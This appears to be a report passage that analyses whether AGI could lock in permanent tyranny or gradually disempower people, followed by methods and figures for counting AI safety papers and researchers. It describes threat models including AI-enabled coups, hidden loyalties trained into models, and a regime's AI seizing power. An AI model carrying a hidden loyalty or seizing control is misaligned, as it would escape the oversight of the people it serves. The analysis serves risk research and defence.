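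A central concern of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is how much governments depend on people. States need soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders, and workers to tax. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, give some idea of what happens when a government relies less on taxing workers. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens have less influence over them. If AI systems did most of the work and the fighting, any government could be in this position, and a strike or a mutiny would do it little harm. The comparison probably understates the danger, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

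Existing AI already makes repression easier. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that those in democracies also have features that enable authoritarianism, such as centralised data about whole populations. These features do not require very accurate or advanced AI. But easier repression does not make a regime permanent, because somebody still has to succeed the ruler.

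AGI could solve a dictatorship's succession problem in ways no earlier technology could. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to train an AI that closely imitated his personality. Copies of it could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and none of them would have grown old. Rulers might also be able to choose the values of the next generation, especially if most of that generation were AI systems built to their specifications. MacAskill points out that such a dictatorship would not need to be totalitarian, since it would have no reason to spy on subjects who are certain never to rebel. Its people could therefore be content and still be locked in.

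To remove its foreign rivals, one country or company would have to get far enough ahead in AI to disarm or absorb all the others. Caplan thought it highly implausible that anyone could keep a monopoly on a breakthrough for long enough, given modern communications. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that a single dominant power will arise in the decades after AGI, because he expects AI to compress a great deal of technological progress into years or decades. If he is right about the speed, a lead of a few months could be decisive, but slower progress would give rivals time to copy the leader, as they did with nuclear weapons.

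### The technical case for institutions that last millions of years

The most detailed argument is in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which concludes that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. This report uses "lock-in" for a state in which later generations cannot change their institutions or values. The paper instead defines it by uncertainty, and counts a feature of the world as locked in once far fewer outcomes remain plausible than before. A locked-in society can therefore keep changing in other ways. For example, a regime might replace its leaders and rewrite its tax laws forever while no one could change its basic aims.

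MacAskill summarises how a dominant world power could fix a constitution indefinitely.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. Every AI system in the army and police obeys the constitution, and together they stop anyone from building systems that do not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
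4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the original goals.

The last step deals with a weakness of every human constitution, which is that later judges decide what the founders meant. MacAskill compares this step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking what they meant.

Each step depends on an assumption. Training an AGI to enforce a constitution requires alignment, and nobody yet knows how to align systems much more capable than people. If alignment fails, the regime's AI may seize power, which might well be an existential catastrophe but would not be the tyranny the rulers planned. Enforcement requires that no outside power can interfere. The final check requires the original AGI to understand the systems it inspects. After a thousand years of technical progress it might not, just as Madison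 would struggle to inspect a nuclear power station. The rulers could avoid this problem by banning research, but they would be less prepared for an asteroid or a new disease.

The argument is also about whether permanent tyranny is possible, not whether rulers would choose it. They would have to want to bind their successors, and perhaps themselves, forever. MacAskill replies that they may not need to bind themselves, because rulers who never die may never change their minds, even if they remain free to.

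### A sudden seizure of power and a slow loss of influence

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the sudden route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AI could let plotters act without many accomplices in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and the government and army would then install the model without knowing about the loyalty. A small group could also have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

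A hidden loyalty is perhaps the most worrying of these, because nothing would look wrong until the day of the coup. By contrast, an army of machines takes years to build, and legislators can notice it during that time. The plotters would also be in danger themselves, because they would have to hand real power to AI systems and trust them to give it back. A coup captures only one country, so the new regime would still have to dominate the rest of the world to threaten humanity's whole future.

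The slow route does not require a plot. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. In the United States, labour's share of national output stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so companies mostly sell things to people who earn their money by working. Once AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, companies that keep employing people lose out to those that use AI. Those that automate can spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Governments come under similar pressure, because a country that keeps humans in charge of defence and administration may fall behind its rivals.

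For a time this could look like success. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be rich and safe, and elections continue, but politicians depend on AI systems to draft legislation and even to learn what the law is. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other basic needs, or lose their basic freedoms. By then they have little bargaining power, and the state can predict and prevent protests.

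The two routes differ in whether foreign competition helps. Caplan sees rival countries as the main protection against lasting tyranny. In the gradual account, rivalry is one reason governments hand control to AI, and competition keeps the process going without anyone needing to preserve a dictator's values. A world of 200 independent countries could therefore be fairly safe from a permanent dictator and still lose control to AI.

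Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that speeds the decline but none that slows it. People act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Workers and voters who expect to lose their influence might likewise organise, and start a major conflict, long before AI could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues consider this possibility, but argue that people may notice the problem and still be unable to stop it, because economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce one another. Jedlička's objection is persuasive about the early years, when people can still strike and vote governments out. It is less reassuring about a society that has already lost those powers, so much depends on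 how early people react.

### A checklist for permanence

Five questions cover the causes that ended past regimes and the assumptions behind the argument for lock-in.

1. Outsiders: can anyone beyond the regime's reach defeat it, or show its officials a better way to live?
2. Cooperation: could soldiers, officials or workers bring it down by refusing to serve?
3. Succession: what makes the next rulers, human or AI, keep the same aims?
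4. Shocks: could it survive its own mistakes, natural disasters and new inventions?
5. Trend: does its chance of falling in any given year keep shrinking?

The last question matters because small risks add up. If outsiders, refusal, succession and shocks each have a 0.5% chance per year of ending a regime, the combined risk is about 2% a year, and the regime lasts 50 years on average. If AI eliminates three of the four causes, the average rises to 200 years, which is very long but not permanent. Even with a total risk of 0.1% a year, the regime has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting a million.

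The result is very different if the risk keeps falling. A regime that begins with a 2% annual risk of ending and halves that risk every ten years has about a two in three chance of lasting forever. MacAskill calls this idea "lock-in escape velocity". The rulers can start without a way to stay in power forever, as long as they last long enough to develop better methods.

The Soviet Union can be compared with an imagined regime led by the president of the country with the most advanced AI. Its army and civil service consist mostly of AI systems loyal to the president personally. The president cancels elections, uses a short technological lead to disarm every other country, and has an AGI enforce a constitution that forbids any challenge.

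| Question | Soviet Union | Imagined regime |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Richer and freer countries, which senior officials could see | None, unless someone has hidden weapons or a rival AI |
| Cooperation | Needed vast numbers of soldiers, officials and workers | Needs very few people |
| Succession | Leaders chose a reformer in 1985 | The AGI keeps the original aims, if its alignment holds |
| Shocks | Survived famine and a German invasion | Unknown, since nobody has run a society this way |
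| Trend | Risk grew as Stalin's generation aged | Risk shrinks if only the regime can do advanced research |

The Soviet Union did badly on outsiders and succession, the two weaknesses that Caplan connects. The imagined regime does much better, but cooperation and succession both depend on AI systems that reliably do what the president intended. A single alignment failure could therefore undo both.

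If the regime's risk halved every ten years, the takeover would remove about 67 of the 100 units of expected value used in the earlier example of escape, again assuming that a future under the regime is worth nothing. A loss of that size is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%. Someone who doubts that the risk would keep falling should call the takeover a global catastrophe instead.

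### Objections to permanence

The economist Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that an institution can be immortal without having stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but it also stops working properly over the years. A partial reply is that organisations change because their members leave or die, whereas exact copies of an AI would not leave or die. Software fails largely because the systems around it change, and a world government could slow this down by banning innovation. But it could not prevent every new situation, and somebody would have to reinterpret the old rules for each one. Hanson is right that immortality alone is little evidence of stable values. Nobody has been able to test whether repeatedly checking an AI against a stored original would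 be enough to keep its values stable.

Rivals might also persist. Hanson doubts that AI will improve suddenly enough for one power to take over the world, and adds that even a regime ruling the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. A billion years is permanent for practical purposes, so his doubt about a takeover matters more. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because the technology spreads easily across borders, police cannot frighten an AI agent into confessing, and automation will leave regimes with many redundant and discontented citizens. Their discontent would matter less to a government that no longer needed their work. Uncontrollable AI agents would seriously threaten a dictator, but if they became powerful enough to overthrow one, the public might not regain control either.

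A more general objection is that nobody can forecast politics over thousands of years. Some people who take lock-in seriously share this worry. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his own case for the importance of AI, and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. One can predict that the ball will stop without predicting where. Similarly, one can argue that death, revolt and foreign rivalry have caused most political change, and that change will slow if all three disappear, without forecasting any particular event in the year 5000.

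This reply is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't enough to estimate a probability. Caplan still gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He conceded that this involved guesswork, but he thinks explicit numbers make disagreements clearer. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also judges lock-in not particularly likely, since a regime would have to overcome serious technical obstacles and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

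### When the remedies conflict

People who fear extinction often want stronger central control, while people who fear tyranny want power spread widely. *Singleton*, an essay on world government, argues that under a single government the danger of nuclear war would fade, there would be a common strategy for pandemics, and workable rules for AI would at least be conceivable. The essay adds that if that government became a stable tyranny with advanced surveillance, it would be an existential catastrophe.

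Caplan's 5% estimate of the risk of lasting tyranny falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the next thousand years, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. If these figures are right and lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, a world government would have to reduce the risk of extinction over the same period by about 25 percentage points to be worth having. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that only a world government could prevent it, should therefore favor one, while someone who puts the risk at 5% should oppose it.

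Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could lead people to create a world government that later turns totalitarian. The Cato Institute adds that people harmed by a world government's policies would have nowhere else to go. 80,000 Hours warns that even without a world government, totalitarians could capture the international bodies that monitor dangerous technology. MacAskill proposes that humanity hold back competition while it works out which values are best. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to hold back competition could also impose its own values permanently.

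Spreading power widely also carries risks, because it gives more people access to dangerous systems and preserves the competition that Kulveit and colleagues blame for pushing humans aside. One compromise is a treaty between countries that remain independent. MacAskill suggests that AI systems could enforce such a treaty if each side could inspect the other's military and police systems and confirm their goals. Nobody can yet do this reliably, and a treaty that could never expire would itself be a form of lock-in.

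The two fears sometimes call for the same measures. Davidson and his co-authors recommend checking models for secret loyalties before governments rely on them. The same methods could help find harmful goals that a model picked up by accident during training, so they would be useful against both a human dictator and a system that nobody controls.

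## How to count the published research

Papers are public, so anyone can count them to test the claim that existential risk from AI gets little research. Recent counts put "safety" at anywhere from a small fraction of 1% to more than 9% of AI papers. Most of that spread comes from decisions about what to count, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing those decisions.

### Four choices behind every count

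Anyone counting safety papers has to choose:

1. The sense of "safety": does a paper on biased hiring software count, or only one on systems that deceive their developers?
2. The body of papers: which conferences, journals, preprints and blog posts to search, and for which years?
3. The classifier: which keywords, people or language model will decide whether a paper qualifies?
4. The denominator: what larger total are the safety papers a share of?

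The count usually depends most on what "safety" means. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, aiming to show that safety research ignores racism. Even with the same papers and classifier, the share that counts as safety research varies widely with the definition. Papers on AI ethics (discrimination, privacy and so on) or the safety of highly capable systems make up 9.2% of the total. The safety papers alone make up 3.1%. Only 28 papers, or 0.04%, are mainly about biological weapons, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming (a model hiding its real aims) or control (preventing a misaligned model from doing damage).

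The total also depends on which papers are searched. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a search that did not depend on conferences. It started with about 350 known safety papers and collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then picked out those that were clearly about safety. The database holds close to 4,000 papers, compared with the 2,182 that Silva and Oduro found. It includes preprints that no conference accepted, but it favours topics close to those of the original 350. Both methods largely miss blog posts, which matter more in this field than in most. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents said they shared their research mainly on the Alignment Forum, a website.

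Small classifier errors greatly distort the count when few papers qualify. Suppose 1,000 out of 50,000 papers are about safety. A classifier that finds all 1,000 but also wrongly accepts 1% of the other 49,000 will count 1,490 papers, which is 49% too many.

Two careful classifications can also reach similar totals by counting different papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered 102,329 conference papers with a list of keywords and then with a language model. They labelled 2,874 papers (2.8%) as purely about safety, which is close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1%. But Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had put under safety, and classified only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. They differ largely because Roytburg and Miller use a broader definition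 of safety that includes robustness and explainability.

The denominator for safety's share of research should match the claim being made. For 2025, Silva and Oduro found 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers. Safety papers were 6.4% of everything the ten conferences accepted, which is the relevant figure for a claim that AI researchers neglect safety. They were just over half of the research on harm from AI (safety and ethics combined), which is the relevant figure for complaints that safety is crowding out ethics.

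### Papers about human extinction

The best-known count comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), in which Bostrom charted how many papers the Scopus database listed in August 2012 on human extinction, dung beetles, Star Trek and the chemical compound zinc oxalate. *Endgame Philosophy* reports that the database listed 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Bostrom used the chart to argue that scholars paid strikingly little attention to human extinction compared with less important topics.

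*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019) repeated the comparison with Google Scholar, searching for work published since 2018.

| Search terms | Results |
|---|---|
| "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 |
| "Human extinction" | 449 |
| "Human extinction", "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 |
| The same, plus asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 |

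Search results for beetles outnumbered those for the original phrase by about four to one, and by less than two to one once the search included synonyms. When the writer excluded entries that were only citations, the beetle count fell to 1,080, below the count for the longest list of risk terms. Reading a sample of the results put beetles ahead again, because all the beetle papers in the sample were about beetles, while many of the others had nothing to do with existential risk. Adding "mass extinction" to the search would have returned thousands more results, but nearly all of them concerned natural history. "Catastrophic risk" was an insurance term for hurricanes and droughts.

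Searching for phrases is a poor way to measure research on AI risk in particular. A search for "human extinction" may miss a paper on how to detect deception by a language model, but will probably include an essay on extinction in science fiction. The beetle chart is reasonable evidence that few scholars in 2012 wrote about human extinction as a topic, but it doesn't measure how much technical work, then or now, might help prevent it.

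Having people read the abstracts solves part of this problem. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) describes a "living bibliography" of existential and global catastrophic risk, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge hosts. Fifty-one participants assessed 10,001 potentially relevant publications, and a neural network trained on their decisions now selects new ones for participants to check. CSER includes a publication only if it is explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of such a risk. For example, it would include an estimate of the chance that an asteroid will kill everyone, but not a study of the geological traces of a past impact.

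The 10,001 publications were only candidates, so that number should not be quoted as the size of the field. The machine's suggestions also include irrelevant publications. CSER's *Key concepts* explains that the models have different targets for recall, the percentage of relevant publications that a model finds. A model with a 95% target will usually have lower precision, the percentage of its suggestions that are relevant, than a model with a 50% target. In one example in CSER's *Machine Learning*, the model flagged 1,278 publications and CSER expected about 307 of them to be relevant, so counting every flagged publication would have overstated the total about fourfold.

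The abstract of *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* calls the volume of relevant research "overwhelming". This seems to contradict Bostrom, but both descriptions can be true, because a few thousand abstracts are too many for one reviewer to read and still very few for an established science. The bibliography also covers asteroids, pandemics and climate change, so even a perfect count would not show how much research addresses AI.

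### The broad count: about 2% of AI research

*The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), gives a widely quoted estimate that researchers published about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. For comparison, ETO's *The state of global AI research* put computer vision at 32%, robotics at 15% and work on human language at 11%. ETO's *AI safety* uses revised data and counts 31,270 safety articles for the same years, still 2% of AI research.

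The share varies a lot between countries. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, and 1% of those from China. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so the 1% covers only Chinese research available in English.

ETO's *How we define AI safety* uses a deliberately broad definition that covers any research focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes explainability, bias, and robustness to noisy or malicious data, as well as alignment. An article on gender bias in a credit-scoring system would count, although it has nothing to do with human extinction.

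ETO's definition is broad, but it leaves out some research on existential risk. It counts only harms that follow directly from what an AI system does, and ETO's example of an article to exclude is one on how AI might eventually destabilise certain types of governments. Research agendas usually don't count either, and work on public policy is less likely to qualify. Much of the literature on AI-backed tyranny would therefore fall outside the 2%, so research on safety in the narrow sense is not necessarily a subset of what ETO measured.

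The classifier adds further uncertainty. ETO's staff labelled a set of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time on the hand-labelled articles, used them to label a much larger set, and trained the classifier, a machine learning model, on the result. ETO says the model produces some false positives and describes all its figures as estimates.

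An update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, still about 2% of AI research. This combined share can hide a lot of growth within the six years. The annual number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, while research on computer vision grew by 121%. If AI research as a whole grew about as fast as computer vision, safety's share nearly doubled over those years. The data stop at the end of 2023, just before safety research grew sharply at the main conferences, so the 2% figure is a fair summary of the earlier period but is out of date for 2026.

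### The 2026 conference count

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives the most current picture. It covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading conferences on machine learning. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers and put each into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning the safety of frontier systems and the problem of misalignment
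- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities.

The first class contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2%. The model then assigned each of these to one of 17 subfields and scored it on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addresses safety.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
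| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share of accepted papers on safety grew about 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but the model found only nine safety papers in 2019. If it missed another nine that year, the true growth was half as large. The share has grown more than fivefold since 2023, and that figure is based on more papers. The conferences accepted 990 more safety papers in 2026 than in 2019, but about 8,300 more papers on other topics.

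The 2026 row does not yet include NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences in 2025. Safety's share has been similar at all three, so the omission probably has little effect on the percentage, but it makes 999 too low as a total for the year. If NeurIPS is as large as it was in 2025 and safety has the same 8.3% share there, it will add about 440 safety papers.

The early figures give some reason to trust the classifier. It accepted only nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019, so even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly accepted only about 0.3% of that year's papers. Such mistakes may have become more common since, because authors now use words such as "alignment" and "safety" more freely.

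Silva and Oduro's figure of 6.4% for 2025 is close to the 6.1% here, even though they added conferences on language and ethics. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two counts could easily share mistakes. Both projects used DeepSeek models, and Silva and Oduro's list of 19 subfields contains all 17 from the other count. Silva and Oduro did test the DeepSeek labels against Google's Gemma, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety 98% of the time. A human reviewer looked at 30 papers on which they disagreed and sided with Gemma on 18, all of which DeepSeek had wrongly kept. The screening was meant to err toward keeping papers, and a second, more detailed reading removed 31% of the safety candidates because safety was only a side issue in them.

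The largest omission from the 2026 count is research that appears outside the main conference programmes, such as workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. According to the post that presents the count, this work makes up a large part of safety research, and the results should be treated as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. That is a narrower question than how much safety research exists. The count is also limited because it used only titles and abstracts, and authors sometimes add a sentence about safety to an abstract or leave the safety implications to the end of the paper.

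A more important limitation for readers interested in existential risk is that the count doesn't score papers on their relevance to it. The seven-point scale measures how central safety is to a paper, so a paper entirely about making chatbots refuse rude requests could score highly. The people who made the count considered adding a score for existential risk, but found that language models judged it poorly and that human judgements sometimes contradicted one another. The subfields are the best available substitute for such a score.

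### Narrowing the count to catastrophic risk

A narrow count can start with the subfields that most clearly concern loss of control, deception, dangerous capabilities or the governance of advanced AI.

| Counted | Papers | Left out | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Interpretability | 657 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | Alignment training | 457 |
| Monitoring | 53 | Adversarial robustness | 298 |
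| Scheming and deception | 34 | Red-teaming | 286 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Safeguards | 199 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Multi-agent safety | 45 |
| Control | 9 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | | |
| Model organisms | 5 | | |
| Biorisk | 3 | | |
| **Total** | **384** | **Total** | **1,944** |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check themselves. Agent foundations is mathematical work on concepts such as agency and goals. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

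The 384 papers are 16.5% of the safety papers and 0.7% of all papers. In Silva and Oduro's data, the same ten subfields contain 226 papers, or 10.4% of the safety papers and 0.3% of all papers. These figures are lower partly because the data end in 2025 and include conferences where such work is rare.

The most disputed choice is to leave out interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One reason to leave it out is that the label covers a lot of curiosity-driven work. Silva and Oduro's rules, for example, count any interpretability paper that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it studies only toy models. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* says that language models offer an enormous number of interesting projects, and that most safety papers probably do little to prevent a catastrophe. Its author was new to the field,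 so this is a first impression, but one formed after sorting thousands of papers.

The case for including interpretability is that it may be needed to catch a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. Such a model's internal workings might provide better evidence than its answers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists interpretability among the ways to find out whether a system is honest. A count of research on deception that left out every interpretability paper would miss some of the most relevant work.

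Leaving out alignment training seems even stranger, since training is how developers try to give a model the aims they intend. The argument for leaving it out is that much of this work may not help with the systems people fear most. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they liked. Delaney and colleagues point out that this gets harder as models improve, because people can't reliably rate work they don't understand. Much of this training is also ordinary product development, with little connection to catastrophe.

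| Narrow count | Papers | Share of safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten subfields only | 384 | 16.5% | 0.7% |
| With alignment training | 841 | 36% | 1.5% |
| With interpretability | 1,041 | 45% | 1.9% |
| With both | 1,498 | 64% | 2.7% |

Counting whole subfields is too coarse to show how many papers address existential risk, but a reader who needs a better figure can take a sample. For example, a reader might take 100 random papers from the 1,114 on interpretability and alignment training and judge that 20 of them address deception or loss of control. The same proportion across both subfields would add about 223 papers, bringing the total to 607, or 1.1% of all the papers the conferences accepted. Sampling takes a few days, and other people can check how the reader classified each paper.

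The other omissions are also debatable. Safeguards and red-teaming help stop a model from assisting someone who wants to build a biological weapon, so a reader mainly worried about misuse would add them. Scalable oversight accounts for 43% of the 384 papers. A reader who thinks most of it is ordinary work on training would remove it, which leaves 220 papers, or 0.4%. None of the 17 subfields is about people using AI to seize power. Papers on that danger would mostly come under policy or strategy, which together have 34 papers in eight years.

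These shares cover the whole period since 2019, and current ones are probably higher. If the ten subfields kept their 16.5% share of safety papers in 2026, they had about 165 papers that year, or 1.4% of the total. So by any reasonable count, only a small part of mainstream AI research addresses catastrophic risk, although that part is growing quickly.

### Who writes the safety papers

The 2026 count also covered organisations connected to the safety papers. Software searched the full texts for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model then checked whether each one employed an author, supported the work or was only mentioned in passing. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available texts had a confirmed connection to at least one of them.

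Among the companies, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together they account for at most a tenth of all the papers, and the share may be lower because some papers may involve more than one of them. A paper counts for a company here even if the company had only one co-author and a university led the project. If a paper counts only for the organisation that led it, Google DeepMind has 42, behind MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers (48), and Mila, a research institute in Montreal (46). That ranking favours institutes and programmes over companies, because the rules for naming them as the leading organisation were looser. The search also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations.

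In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose texts were available were, or 16%. Nine papers are too few to establish a trend, but about a third of all the papers from 2019 to 2025 had such a connection, which also points to a decline. The dedicated organisations are publishing far more than they used to, but everyone else's output has grown even faster.

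This change could mean that ordinary AI researchers have begun to take the danger seriously, which would weaken the claim that the danger is neglected. It could also mean that researchers are calling familiar kinds of work "safety" because the word has become fashionable. The count does not show which explanation is right. It may also exaggerate the change, because a fixed list of organisations will miss new ones. Philanthropic support is concentrated in one large grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, which appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten.

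### Safety's share of what companies publish

A company's total number of safety publications doesn't show its priorities, since Google DeepMind publishes far more research of every kind than Anthropic does. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to estimate safety's share of each company's output. It used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index of publications. Google's Gemini model estimated the probability that each item was about safety from its title alone. In the resulting estimates, safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind from a low level, and falling at Anthropic. According to the post, people judging by recent output alone might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

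The data don't support so strong a conclusion. OpenAI's blog seems to have a higher bar for publication than Anthropic's, and neither is much like an index of academic papers. The margins of error around the companies' trends overlap or nearly do. Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also pointed out that the search had missed a separate alignment blog where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts, and the author agreed to add them in a new version. Anthropic's apparent decline may also reflect an increase in posts about its products rather than a reduction in safety research.

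Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research that it can safely publish, which makes safety look like a small part of its work even if safety has a larger place in its research on language models. Safety researchers there also told the post's author that it was difficult to get resources or permission to publish.

Secrecy can also make a company look better. Frontier companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build more capable models, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all the research they do. In an invented example, two companies each run 100 research projects, 20 of them about safety. Company A publishes 16 of its safety projects and 8 of the others. Company B publishes 5 of its safety projects and 40 of the others, mostly in science. Safety makes up 67% of what Company A publishes and 11% of what Company B publishes, although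 it accounts for 20% of the projects at both.

Delaney and colleagues sorted safety research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by type, rather than measuring it as a percentage of total output. They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on the companies' websites or whose first author worked at one of them. Of the 80 papers that concerned large-scale accidents or misuse, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. One was about model organisms, and none were about control or the risks of several AI systems interacting.

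Some of those gaps came from the method. A search for safety terms in titles would miss *Melting Pot*, Google DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. An earlier version of the study also left out relevant papers because of a fault in its code, which the authors corrected in September 2024. They add that a company might not publish some of its safety research because the results would help competitors or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard, or because nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper.

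For these reasons, a list of publications is good evidence that a company has worked on the problems it covers, but a problem's absence from the list is poor evidence that the company hasn't worked on it. The list is an even worse guide to how the company divides its effort. One reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* objected that the important question is what fraction of the work on frontier language models is about safety, and that companies publish little of their work on those models.

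## How to count the people who work on it

A headcount, unlike a count of papers, can include people who never publish. Recent estimates of how many people work on existential risk from AI range from about 1,100 to a few thousand worldwide. Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff alone range from 15 to about 200. All these numbers involve some guesswork, and the largest disagreements are over who counts as working on safety.

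### Two methods and what they miss

One method is to list the organisations that work on the problem, estimate how many staff at each work on it, and add up the estimates. The total is usually in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half the week on safety count as one. This method misses people whose employers are not on the list, such as a researcher who studies deception by language models in an ordinary computer science department. It can also count too many people at a broad institute where only some of the staff work on advanced AI.

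The other method is to search public profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, for job descriptions that match. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used employee profiles to estimate how many people in the United States design, train and deploy AI systems. A search can find people at any employer, but it misses anyone without a profile or with a vague job title. Some AI companies call researchers and engineers "members of technical staff", regardless of what they work on. Profiles can also be out of date, and people may exaggerate their work.

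Job advertisements are a poor substitute for profiles. CSET found about 1.6 million advertisements for AI development jobs in the United States since 2010, but far fewer people may have filled them, because employers often advertise the same job again when someone leaves.

### From 300 to 1,100 or more

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, previously estimated that the field had 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs). *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised that estimate to 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. The estimate covers only direct work on existential risk, so it excludes people still training for such work, people working on other harms from AI, and engineers who built systems mainly for another purpose, even if safety researchers might use them.

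Hilton combined three estimates, two of which adapted earlier counts by Gavin Leech and Stephen McAleese.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical | Governance and strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations | 196 | 151 | 347 |
| Leech's count, adapted | 580 | 100 | 680 |
| McAleese's count, adapted | 267 | 81 | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, and it is less affected by a single high estimate than an ordinary average is. Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in supporting roles, but the interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the figure is close to a guess.

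The estimate on the 80,000 Hours page rose from 300 to 400 because of about two days of more careful estimating, not new hiring. Anyone who compared the two versions of the page would have seen what looked like growth of a third in the field.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives a new count based on a longer list of organisations. McAleese checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and research output, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. The result was about 600 FTEs in technical safety and about 500 in other work, such as policy, governance and advocacy.

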